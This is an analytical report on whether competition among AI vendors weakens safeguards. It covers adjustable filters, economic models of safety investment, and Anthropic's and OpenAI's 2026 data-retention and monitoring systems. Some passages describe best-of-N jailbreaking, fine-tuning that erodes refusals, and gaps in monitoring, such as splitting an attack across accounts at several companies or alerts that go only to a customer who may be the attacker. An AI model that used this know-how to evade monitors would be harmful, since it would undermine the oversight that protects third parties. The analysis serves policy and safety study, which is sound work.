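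Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), an investment firm's survey of business spending on AI, puts the share much lower, at 19% of use (up from 11% a year earlier) and only 4% of spending. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has a reason to like that result. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) gives a similar picture, although its author works for the AI developer Reflection and argues for open weights. It reports that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of models through vendors' interfaces in finished products. Because Menlo and this author have opposite interests but agree that a few vendors still dominate, they are probably right. The gateway figures are probably too high because gateways attract customers who want to switch between models.

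None of these figures measures whether companies tune the models they use. A company that downloads a model and uses it unchanged adds as much to the open-weight share as one that retrains it.

The evidence on tuning is thinner and mostly anecdotal. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss thinks a few specialists, such as the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition, train models more than ever, while everyone else has stopped and now adjusts the prompts, tools and tests around a standard model. If Voss is right, much of the demand for tuning that OpenAI once served has disappeared rather than moved to other vendors.

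The supply of tunable models has clearly shifted towards open weights. Demand among companies that still tune models has probably shifted too, since OpenAI has nothing recent for them to train and the newest open-weight models are good. But fewer companies may well be tuning models overall. Counts of training jobs from Google, Microsoft and the large hosts would settle the matter.

Buyers don't cite safety rules as a reason for switching. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, points to price relative to performance. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. A software executive interviewed by Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, mentioned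 cost, faster responses and the risk that an AI lab might launch a competing product. Kulp found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business, though they were more popular in highly regulated industries. Control over data presumably matters more in those industries than freedom from refusals.

These accounts can't rule out a desire for fewer refusals as a motive, since a company might not tell a reporter about it, but they suggest that it is a minor one. Whatever its motive, a hospital that moves to its own servers loses the vendor's filters and monitoring.

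### What a customer can loosen without leaving

The table compares what customers may change at the main closed vendors, with an open-weight model for reference. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic cover only written instructions.

| Vendor | Default | What customers can loosen | Who must approve | Fixed floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 2.5 and later) | Adjustable filters off | Already off; customers can switch them on | Nobody | Child safety; on Google Cloud, also sensitive personal data |
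| Amazon (Nova Lite and Pro) | Moderation of a long list of subjects | Settings for safety, sensitive content, fairness and security | Amazon | Protection of children and privacy |
| Microsoft | Filters block medium and high severity | Filter strictness, the filters themselves, abuse monitoring | Nobody for strictness; Microsoft for the rest | Code of Conduct, by contract |
| OpenAI | Trained refusals | Refusals that OpenAI leaves adjustable | Nobody | Hard rules in its Model Spec |
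| Anthropic | Trained refusals | Refusals that Anthropic leaves adjustable | Nobody | Includes sexual material involving minors |
| Open-weight model on the customer's servers | Trained refusals | Refusals, by retraining; no vendor filter or monitoring applies | Nobody | None that the developer can enforce |

Amazon's default safeguards are the broadest. AWS's *Responsible use*, its guide to the first generation of Nova models, lists subjects ranging from malware and self-harm to insults and profanity. The hospital's overdose questions would involve at least two of them, self-harm and the misuse of controlled substances. Since October 2025 the hospital has been able to request an exception. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced adjustable settings for businesses that work with sensitive content and have Amazon's approval for their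 use. At launch the settings covered two models in one American region. Amazon tells interested customers to contact their account manager.

Microsoft requires approval for switching filters off or changing abuse monitoring, and only customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program may apply. Some advanced models have stricter criteria for turning monitoring off.

One advantage of these procedures is that an account manager is more likely to know whether the applicant runs an intensive care unit than someone who sees only a web form. But the procedures also favour large customers. A small clinic with the same questions and no account team can't apply to Microsoft, and might turn to Google or an open-weight model. If the people who manage a customer's account also influence whether it gets an exception, a valuable customer may get one too easily. Outsiders can't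 easily judge whether this happens, because the approvals are private.

One vendor may give every customer terms that another grants only as an exception. Amazon doesn't store or review any customer's requests on Bedrock, whereas Microsoft's customers must apply for reduced monitoring. These terms predate vendors' open fights over how much data to keep, but they already show that comparing only filters would miss much of what customers can negotiate.

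The safeguards that customers can't change overlap most on child protection. Google and Amazon both give it as an example, and Amazon may report apparent child abuse images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Privacy is the next most common, with fixed safeguards at Amazon and on Google Cloud. Vendors lose few respectable customers by refusing to loosen either, which may help explain why both have stayed fixed. Fixed rules are harder to set for fraud and malware, because a security firm may have a good reason to ask about both.

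### Why Google switched its filters off

Among these vendors, Google has most clearly loosened a default. *Safety settings*, part of Google's manual for developers, describes adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass safeguards. All are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. In November 2025, the same manual still described a default that blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, but Google had already exempted its newer stable models, for which the default was to block nothing. Google therefore loosened the default with new generations of models, while older models kept their filters.

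Looser defaults apply to large businesses as well as individual developers. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists "off" as the default filter setting from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards. With the filter off, customers don't receive harm scores. Another setting also blocks nothing but returns the scores so that customers can apply their own rules, though Google restricts access to it.

Google attributes its looser default to "the model's inherent safety", which it says makes additional filters unnecessary for most uses. Google may instead have loosened the default to keep customers who disliked blocked answers.

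Google dropped the filters for better-trained models and kept them for the rest, which fits fairly well with its explanation that better training made them redundant. But a vendor responding to competition might do the same, since it is trying to sell its new models, and changing an old one could disrupt customers who rely on its behaviour.

Rivals' behaviour is some evidence that competition did not cause the change. Microsoft still blocks medium- and high-severity content by default, which would be odd if customers were leaving over filters. Google also doesn't seem to have gained much from the change. Menlo Ventures estimates that Google's share of business spending on model access fell from 21% to 9% over the following year, though many other things affect that share, and Google might have lost even more with the filters on. Still, a default that any customer can change in a line of code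 is unlikely to decide many contracts.

Google's explanation that training makes the filters unnecessary is weakest for tuned models. Customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 models, and fine-tuning can weaken the refusals learned in training. If the filters are also off by default in tuned versions, a customer could lose both safeguards without asking to lose either. A vendor that turned filters off only because training had replaced them would have good reason to turn them back on after a customer changes that training.

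A direct test would send the same harmful requests to an older model with its filter on, a newer model with the filter off, and the newer model with the filter on. In an invented example, the older model gives harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests, and the newer model without the filter gives 15. Google could fairly claim that its product had become safer, but whether the filter was redundant would depend on the third result. The filter was doing almost nothing if switching it on lowers the newer model's figure from 15 to 14, but Google gave up a real safeguard if the figure falls to 3.

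The answer might be fewer blocked questions from nurses, so the test should include legitimate requests too. It should also record how serious each harmful answer is, because the filters in Google's developer service rate how likely content is to be unsafe, not how much harm it could do. Repeating the test on tuned models would show whether the explanation holds for them, since that is where it is most doubtful.

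Even complete results would not show why Google loosened the default, because the two explanations could both be true. Better training makes a looser default less risky, and competition gives a vendor a reason to adopt one. Separating the two would require internal Google records showing whether sales staff reported losing customers over blocked answers, whether the safety team measured the filters' effect before the change, and which of these reports or measurements the decision-makers saw.

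## When competition lowers or raises safety in economic models

Whether a vendor loosens a safeguard because of its rivals depends on how much business it loses with the strict setting and what other losses the looser one would cause. Economists have built small formal models of this choice, which leave out most of what happens in a real market. The models still help identify the conditions under which competition would lower safety, and in some of them competition raises it instead.

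### Two vendors and an open-weight model

In a hypothetical market, two vendors keep strict safeguards and take in 50 each. For each vendor, 35 comes from customers who don't mind the safeguards, such as a bank with a help desk, and 15 from customers who would prefer a looser model. If only one vendor loosens its safeguards, it wins the other's 15 and takes in 65, while the strict vendor keeps 35. The looser vendor also bears an expected cost, L, from lawsuits, bad press and customers who leave after a scandal. If both loosen, each takes in 50 again but also bears L.

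If its rival is strict, a vendor earns 50 by staying strict and 65 − L by loosening. If its rival has loosened, it earns 35 by staying strict and 50 − L by loosening. When L is below 15, loosening earns more in either case, so both vendors loosen. As long as L is above 0, both then earn less than if neither had loosened. With L at 10, for example, each earns 40 instead of 50. With L at 20, neither loosens.

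If an open-weight model is also available and both vendors stay strict, the customers who want a looser model leave and each vendor earns only 35. The outcome then depends on whether those customers would come back to a vendor that loosened.

| Situation | Neither loosens | Only one loosens | Both loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 50 each | 65 − L; the strict vendor gets 35 | 50 − L each |
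| Open-weight model, all would come back | 35 each | 65 − L; the strict vendor gets 35 | 50 − L each |
| Open-weight model, half would come back | 35 each | 50 − L; the strict vendor gets 35 | 42.5 − L each |

If they would all come back, the temptation to loosen grows. With L at 20, one vendor now loosens and earns 45, while the other does better by staying strict. With L at 10, both loosen and earn 40, as before, but an agreement to stay strict would now leave each with 35, so the vendors no longer have a shared interest in keeping the safeguard.

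If only half would come back, there is less business to win, and with L at 10, one vendor loosens while the other stays strict, because a second vendor that loosened would earn only 32.5. The businesses that moved to open-weight models in 2026 mostly mentioned price and control over data, so looser refusals alone might not bring many of them back. An open-weight alternative can therefore add to the pressure on vendors or relieve some of it.

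Better-known models of AI competition deal with the race to build powerful AI first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews several of them, including work by Armstrong and colleagues (2016) in which the value of arriving first weakens the incentive to be safe. Competition over customization doesn't end when one vendor gets there first. A vendor can loosen a filter for one customer, tighten it again next year, and lose a contract without losing the market. One finding from Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms choosing how fast to advance still seems relevant. Restraint is harder to sustain when the firms can hide their capabilities. Vendors can hide the concessions they make in private contracts, which probably makes restraint harder for them too.

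### How a minimum standard can lower safety

The two-vendor example assumes that the vendor decides whether a safeguard is on or off. The safety of a customized model also depends on the downstream firm, which adapts the model and sells or uses the result. In *Fine-Tuning Games*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) modelled the relationship between this firm and the upstream provider. The two first agree how to split the revenue from the finished product. The provider then develops the model to some level of performance, and the downstream firm decides how much further to improve it. Depending on its costs and likely revenue, the downstream firm may improve the model, sell it as it is, or not take part.

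The same researchers added safety and regulation in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the two companies invest in. The provider brings it to a level β0, and the downstream firm raises it to β1. Their profits are:

- Provider: δrβ1 − c0β0²
- Downstream firm: (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the provider receives a share δ of that revenue. The constants c0 and c1 determine how expensive safety work is for each company. Costs are quadratic, so each additional unit of safety costs more than the last.

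With r = 4, c0 = c1 = 1 and revenue split equally (δ = 0.5), each unit of final safety brings each company 2 in revenue. The downstream firm's marginal cost reaches 2 once it has raised safety by 1, so it always adds 1 to whatever level it receives. The provider also invests up to 1. Final safety is therefore 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

Suppose a regulator requires the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 1.9, slightly below what the market already delivers. The provider knows the firm must reach 1.9 even if it receives a model with no safety work. If the provider invests nothing, it collects 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, which is more than 3, so it invests nothing. The downstream firm does all the safety work and is left with 0.19, just enough to stay in business. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.9.

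The table gives the outcome under this rule and several others.

| Minimum standard | Provider's investment (β0) | Final safety (β1) | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 for the downstream firm | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 for the downstream firm | 0.26 | 2.5 | 4.93 | 0 |
| 1.5 for the provider | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 4 |
| 1.5 for the provider, 3 for the downstream firm | 1.5 | 3 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

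With these numbers, any minimum between 1.5 and 2 that applies only to the downstream firm makes the product less safe. A stricter minimum raises safety, but the provider does only enough to keep the firm from giving up, and takes all the profit.

Minimums for both companies raise safety to 3 and leave both earning more. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the provider had invested 1.5, the downstream firm would earn 4 by stopping at 2.5 and only 3.75 by going on to 3. The provider would then earn 2.75, less than the 3 it gets without any agreement, so it wouldn't invest the 1.5. Both companies benefit from the rule because it makes the promise binding. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

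The equal split exaggerates how far the provider withdraws. In the full version of the game, the two companies bargain over δ after learning the rules. In an example where r, c0 and c1 all equal 1 and the downstream firm faces a minimum of 0.49, the bargain that maximizes combined profit gives the provider about 88% of the revenue. The provider then invests 0.245, almost as much as the 0.25 it would invest without a rule. Safety still falls, but only from 0.5 to 0.49.

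The effect doesn't depend on particular parameter values. Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed split that gives both companies a share, some minimum just below the unregulated level will backfire. The range of such minimums is wider when the provider takes a larger share. They also ran almost 50,000 simulations of a version with both safety and performance, and again found that weak rules backfired when they applied mainly to the downstream firm.

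For a hospital, the minimum could be a health regulator's standard for clinical software. If the hospital has to test and repair its overdose model anyway, the provider has less reason to ensure that refusals survive fine-tuning. But the economic model includes only one provider, so we can't learn from it whether a rival would make the provider more or less careful.

### Why competing firms may invest more in safety

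*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds competition among the downstream firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee for using the provider's model and decides how much safety training to add with its own data. Finally, the agencies decide how much to sell.

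The model affects each agency's cost per sale, which is:

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the number of safety examples the agency adds, and n is the number the provider has used, plus one to represent the untrained model's basic safety. The provider's examples are less relevant to travel, so they count for less. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of them improve safety as much as 100 of the agency's own. The constant b determines how much accidents cost the agency, and β (which no longer means the level of safety) determines how quickly training reduces that cost. If β is 1, doubling the effective number of examples halves the cost of accidents. The constant a covers the costs that training can't remove.

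Each agency aims for a certain effective total and adds whatever part of it the provider doesn't supply. If the provider supplies more than that total, the agency adds nothing.

Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximize the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more, partly by taking bookings from other agencies, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. If five agencies offer fairly close substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that a reduction in one agency's cost per sale is worth 2.3 times as much to that agency as to the whole industry. If β is also 1, the agency aims for about one and a half times as much safety training as would maximize the industry's profit.

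However, adding competitors can lower each agency's safety target. In a crowded market, each agency sells less, so it gains less from making every sale cheaper. With the same settings, going from two agencies to five lowers each one's target by about 17%. The provider's incentive to train grows with the number of agencies, because its training benefits all its customers at once. With enough customers, it may do so much training that the agencies have no reason to add any of their own.

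The provider may still invest too little in safety. In the basic version of the model, it pays nothing for accidents and invests only because it can charge more for a safer model. Bargaining gives it only part of what the agencies save. If it gets half through a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it uses a quarter as many examples as would be best for the industry, as long as the agencies still add their own. The agencies would jointly pay for more examples, but each negotiates separately. Charging by the token weakens the provider's incentive further.

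Tsoy finds that a minimum does not backfire. One below what the agencies already achieve changes nothing, and a higher one never makes the provider invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems to matter most. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the provider decides how much to invest, so the provider can leave the work to the downstream firm without being paid less. In Tsoy's, the provider invests first. If it invests nothing, the agencies face a larger training bill and will agree only to a lower fee. A minimum would not backfire in the simpler model either if the companies bargained over a flat fee after the provider invested.

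In practice, safety may be settled before or after the price. A hospital buying a finished model can assess its safety before agreeing a price, if it knows how. Once the contract is running, however, the price is fixed, and the vendor decides how carefully to maintain the model and repair its refusals after each round of tuning. Backfiring is more plausible in this second case.

Tsoy also considers competition among providers, which is closer to AI vendors' situation. If an agency can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, it can negotiate a lower fee. But the provider still earns the same amount from each further improvement in safety, so its investment doesn't change. This holds only if switching is somewhat difficult, because otherwise providers would undercut each other until none made a profit. An agency that actually switches to an open-weight model loses any further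 safety training a provider would have done.

These encouraging results cover only ordinary accidents, such as bad advice or offensive answers, which become steadily rarer with more training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also assumes that the downstream firms are alike and that AI gives none of them a large enough advantage to drive out the others.

### When a vendor gains by being less open

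*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that competition can push vendors away from publishing their models' weights, even though customers have the most freedom to adapt a model when they hold its weights. The paper's economic model covers the cost of adaptation and leaves out safety, but it helps explain when a vendor would want to give up control.

An established vendor sells an AI model to a business that adapts it, knowing that a cheaper rival will arrive later. The vendor chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning what information, tools and rights it provides for adaptation. Openness makes its model easier to adapt, so the business uses it more, but the published tools and documentation also make the rival's model easier to adapt. If the business switches, it loses the benefit of the experience it has gained with the first vendor's model.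 It stays with the first vendor if that experience saves it at least as much as the published material would save it with the rival.

When experience matters little, the vendor can't expect to keep the customer, so it charges a high fee, opens up fully and lets the customer leave. The researchers call this strategy Harvest. When experience matters more, the vendor may keep the high fee but restrict openness, which they call Defend. When experience matters a great deal, the vendor may do best with Dominate, which combines a low fee with somewhat more openness so that the customer gains enough experience to stay.

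With the numbers behind one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations, the vendor makes a profit of about 36 from Defend, 26 from Dominate and 25 from Harvest. It therefore chooses Defend and sets openness at 0.32, although it could go up to 0.55. The threat of a rival makes this vendor less open, and in practice a vendor that keeps its weights to itself also keeps its filters and monitoring in place. Xu and colleagues mention Meta, which published its Llama weights through 2025 but did not publish those of Muse Spark in 2026. That fits the model, although Meta could have had other reasons.

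Forcing the vendor to open up fully doesn't necessarily help its customers. A vendor that would have chosen Dominate may give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, which leads the business to adapt the model less than before. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, likewise find that the legal definition of open source affects what a provider releases, since laws such as the EU AI Act exempt open-source models from some obligations. Neither paper weighs these effects against the safeguards lost when a vendor publishes its weights.

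### When customers pay for fewer safeguards

In both supply-chain models, firms benefit financially from safety. Laufer and colleagues assume that a safer product brings in more revenue, and Tsoy assumes that the downstream firm pays for accidents. These assumptions are reasonable for a travel agency whose chatbot misleads its own customers, but less so for a hospital that would pay more for a model that refuses less, when the risk is that someone uses the model to poison a stranger.

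If safety brings in no revenue, r is zero in Laufer and colleagues' formulas, and neither company invests more than the legal minimum. The pair of minimums that made both companies richer now only costs them money, so they would have no reason to ask for it. If customers pay extra for a less safe product, r is negative and the companies have even more reason to resist the minimums. Competing vendors might still welcome a common rule because both lose by loosening, as in the two-vendor example, but that reason disappears if enough customers would leave for an open-weight model.

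Tsoy's model changes in a similar way when others bear some of the costs, because the constant b includes only those the firm itself bears. If the firm bears a quarter of the costs, its target for safety training falls by half when β is 1. Competition could then do harm. In the market with five agencies, a feature that makes each sale worth one dollar more to customers has the same effect on profits as a one-dollar reduction in costs, so the agency that introduces it also values it 2.3 times as much as the industry does. Competition strengthens the incentive to provide whatever customers reward, so if that feature is a looser safeguard, the rivalry that made the agencies invest heavily in safety will also make them loosen it too eagerly.

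In the traditional model of product safety described in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016), a monopolist and a competitive industry choose the same level of safety, which is also the best one for society. The model leaves out harm to other people by assuming that the product can injure only its buyer, who knows how safe it is. It also assumes that expected harm and production costs rise in proportion to sales. Because buyers will pay less for a dangerous product, a seller chooses the level of safety that minimizes the cost of production plus the expected harm.

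AI customization violates at least two of these assumptions. Buyers rarely notice when fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals, and the harm often falls on others. Daughety and Reinganum point out that if buyers can't observe safety and the seller isn't liable, the seller will spend nothing on it. The seller will also spend nothing if all the harm falls on strangers and nobody has to compensate them. Either way, a monopolist would neglect safety too, so weak safeguards at a vendor are not evidence that competition weakened them.

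### Can a strict vendor compete on price?

Another weakness of the two-vendor example is that it keeps prices fixed. A strict vendor could offer a discount to keep customers who want a looser model. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) use this possibility to argue that stronger competition usually doesn't make suppliers less ethical, even when customers prefer unethical ones.

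Suppose a strict model is worth 20 less to a customer than a loosened one, so a strict vendor has to cut its price by 20 to keep the customer. If avoiding the harm from loosening is worth 50 to the vendor, because of its conscience or the lawsuits it expects, the vendor does better to stay strict. If it is worth only 10, the vendor loosens. The number of rivals doesn't affect this comparison. Closer competition means that a strict vendor loses more sales if it doesn't offer the discount, but it also reduces the profit on each sale, so the vendor gains less by loosening. Under Dewatripont and Tirole's assumptions, these effects cancel out exactly.

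This changes the result of the first example, in which two vendors competed for the hospital. The standard model sold for 80 and the loosened one for 100, and loosening brought an expected cost of 50. Assume those prices were the most the hospital would pay. A vendor with a loosened model must charge at least 50 to cover its expected cost, which leaves the hospital at most 50 better off. A vendor with the standard model could charge 25 and leave the hospital 55 better off. The vendor with the standard model therefore wins the contract, so competition no longer leads vendors to loosen their models.

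Dewatripont and Tirole identify two situations in which competition does lower standards. In one, prices can't adjust. In the other, a strict supplier can't afford to offset its strictness with a discount, so it has to copy its less scrupulous rivals to survive. The second could happen in AI. A vendor that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs to earn well above its running costs, and may be competing with an open-weight model whose developer charges nothing. A discount may also be useless to a hospital whose staff need an answer about an overdose, because access to a model is cheap compared with the work it supports.

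Ponthière and Stevens criticize Dewatripont and Tirole's conclusion in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, arguing that markets transmit moral values imperfectly and therefore produce too few moral actions. Even if Dewatripont and Tirole are right, they show only that competition does not change standards. A vendor that cares little about strangers and expects few lawsuits will loosen its safety defaults whether or not it has rivals.

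Competition may also reduce L itself. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) models sellers who invest in safety partly to protect their reputations. As their products become more alike, each seller gains less from a good reputation. A vendor whose AI model is hard to replace would lose years of high profits after a scandal, while one that earns almost nothing on each sale would lose little. By this reasoning, safeguards should weaken most where AI models are nearly interchangeable.

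The table compares the main assumptions and results.

| Model | What safety does for the seller | Who bears the harm | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vendors, fixed prices | Loses some customers, avoids L | Vendor bears L; strangers may bear more | Both loosen if L is below 15 |
| Laufer and colleagues | Raises revenue | Not modelled separately | Not modelled |
| Tsoy | Cuts accident costs or allows higher fees | Mainly the downstream firm | Firms invest more than is best for industry profit |
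| Daughety and Reinganum, traditional model | Raises the price buyers will pay | Buyers who know the risk | None on safety |
| Dewatripont and Tirole | May lose customers, but satisfies the seller's conscience | Often people outside the sale | None if prices can adjust |

### What evidence would show a harmful race

The models' results differ mainly because their assumptions about customers differ, so the first question is whether customers reward looser safeguards. Ordinary users seem to like them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) tested how 480 participants reacted to different kinds of refusal, and found that they preferred full compliance whether their motives were harmless or malicious. But the participants weren't choosing a supplier for a business, and a hospital, for example, also has to consider its patients and legal risk. Better evidence would be lost contracts, customer complaints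 about refusals, and vendors changing their safeguards soon after a rival does.

A vendor can sometimes satisfy customers who want fewer refusals without making its model more dangerous. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared how often 21 models refused harmless requests with how often they complied with harmful ones, and found almost no correlation (−0.03). The models refused between 0.26% and 40.7% of harmless requests, and several rarely complied with harmful ones. A comparison between models can't show how hard it would be to improve any one of them. But it does mean that a fall in refusals isn't enough to show that safety has declined, and that researchers also need to check whether the model gives more harmful answers.

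Vendors' costs matter as much as customers' wishes. Suppose loosening a safeguard causes total harm of 60 and is worth 25 to the customers who wanted it. In the two-vendor example without an open-weight model, each vendor has 15 of business at stake. A vendor therefore loosens the safeguard if its share of the harm, L, is below 15, or a quarter of the total, and keeps it if L is higher. It can loosen even though the harm far exceeds the benefit. Court judgments, insurance premiums and customers lost after scandals would all help to estimate the vendor's share. Liability rules would increase that share, provided they raised the combined costs of the vendor and its customer. If they only shifted an existing cost from the customer to the vendor, Tsoy's model suggests that fees would rise and safety would stay the same.

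Evidence about prices could help show whether weak safeguards come from competition or neglect. If strict vendors keep their customers by charging less, Dewatripont and Tirole's argument applies and competition is probably not the cause. If customers leave despite large discounts, or strict vendors can't afford to offer any, a race to loosen safeguards is more likely. Where the customers go also matters. A strict vendor losing them to another closed vendor might be able to keep its safeguards if both followed the same rule, but the rule would not bring back customers who had left for an open-weight model.

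## How AI vendors have responded to rivals and customers

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models. Many customers then refused to use the models, and OpenAI promised businesses the privacy that Anthropic had withdrawn. By September 1, Anthropic had announced a replacement that leaves the data on customers' own servers, and had temporarily restored zero retention for some customers.

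### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* required every prompt and answer to be stored for 30 days, including those of customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The rule covered two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5 was on general sale with extra safeguards, mainly against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

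The storage rule changed nothing for most customers because Anthropic already stored their conversations. It did affect organisations with zero-retention contracts, which a hospital with patient records might well have. Those organisations could turn storage on or stay with an older Claude model.

Anthropic's reason for requiring data logs was that some attacks can only be detected across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't tell the two-hundredth attempt from the first. OpenAI saw the same problem. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave the example, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's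 software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

Only a small group of approved reviewers could read the data Anthropic stored, and they could open a conversation only if it showed signs of serious harm or the customer asked in writing. A log they couldn't alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted most data after 30 days but could keep material it judged suspicious for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

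Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. An adviser quoted in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) described an "almost allergic reaction" among companies. The adviser was anonymous, but his firm works closely with Anthropic, so he had little reason to exaggerate. The ARC Prize Foundation, known for its reasoning tests, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the secret questions.

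These customers worried about trade secrets and promises to their own clients, not about refusals. Anthropic had expected them to object. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". The two-vendor example in the previous section follows the same reasoning.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's replacement

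OpenAI did not follow, and in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19, it reaffirmed that eligible business customers could use its models with zero data retention. It also previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. The difference between the two companies was smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI also keeps records of requests for up to 30 days by default and requires customers to get approval for zero retention. The companies disagreed about whether to exempt any customers from retention when the model is very capable.

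A day later Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, appeared to confirm reports that Anthropic would let customers hold the data. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes him as saying the company had been working on this with more than 100 customers. Anthropic announced the system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. The same day, it also released Fable 5.1 and cut by 75% the price of having Claude refer back to material it had already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presents all three as a response to customers' concerns.

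Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a customer store its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. It sends any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

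Private Safety Processing also searches stored conversations for patterns. Either the customer stores the conversations on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. When the software finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can then decide whether to act against the account, and the customer can share more information if it wants to appeal. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero retention.

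The table compares these arrangements for a customer that uses all the privacy options open to it.

| Arrangement | Where conversations are stored | Search for patterns across requests | Who can investigate an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Nowhere under Anthropic's control | No | The customer, from its own records |
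| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | Yes | The customer |
| OpenAI's ordinary zero retention | Nowhere under OpenAI's control | No | The customer, from its own records |
| Zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer's infrastructure | Yes | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity |

### What the new systems can miss

Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a nurse's password and uses the hospital's account to plan a cyberattack, the hospital wants to know and is well placed to investigate. Alerts work badly when the customer is the attacker, or when its security team is too busy to read them. The customer also has less reason to investigate thoroughly when the harm falls on strangers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe any report to Anthropic that would let it step in.

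OpenAI does get a report, but may find it hard to interpret. A security firm testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into one could both produce a severe alert in the same category. Without the conversations, OpenAI can't easily tell them apart, and might suspend the security firm or let the criminal continue. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks the design is feasible and the hard part is verifying what it finds. He says Anthropic, under its June rule, wanted enough material to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case material with the customer.

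An attacker could also split the work among accounts at several companies. With separate storage for each company, no single set of records would contain the whole attack, although OpenAI might suspect one if it received alerts from several customers at once. And if the software misses a new kind of attack, investigators who later learn about it can't search old conversations without asking every customer for access.

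It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. The DeepLearning.AI article noted that neither company had published an independent audit or explained how its software would read data that its employees supposedly couldn't. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper. The most useful evidence would come from running the same mock attack under the June rule and each new system, then comparing how much of it each one catches.

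### Was this a loosening?

Anthropic's own reasoning implies that the temporary exemption loosened its safeguards. The company had said that it couldn't detect some attacks without storing conversations, but it let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 without storage before the replacement was ready. In November it extended the exemption to Fable 5.2. Filters still check each request as it arrives, the exemption covers only customers' internal business applications (with some exceptions for products built on Claude), and Anthropic can withdraw it. But for several months these customers have had the gap in attack detection that the June rule was meant to close.

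I would be wrong to judge the permanent system only against the June rule, because many customers had refused that rule.

A rule that catches most attacks but covers few customers can protect people less than a weaker rule that nearly all customers accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June rule catches 80% of attacks but only 30% of zero-retention customers accept it, while the replacement catches 60% and 90% accept it. If attacks are spread evenly among these customers, the June rule catches 24% of all attacks and the replacement catches 54%. This somewhat overstates the replacement's advantage, because customers who refused the June rule and stayed with an older Claude model had a less capable tool to misuse.

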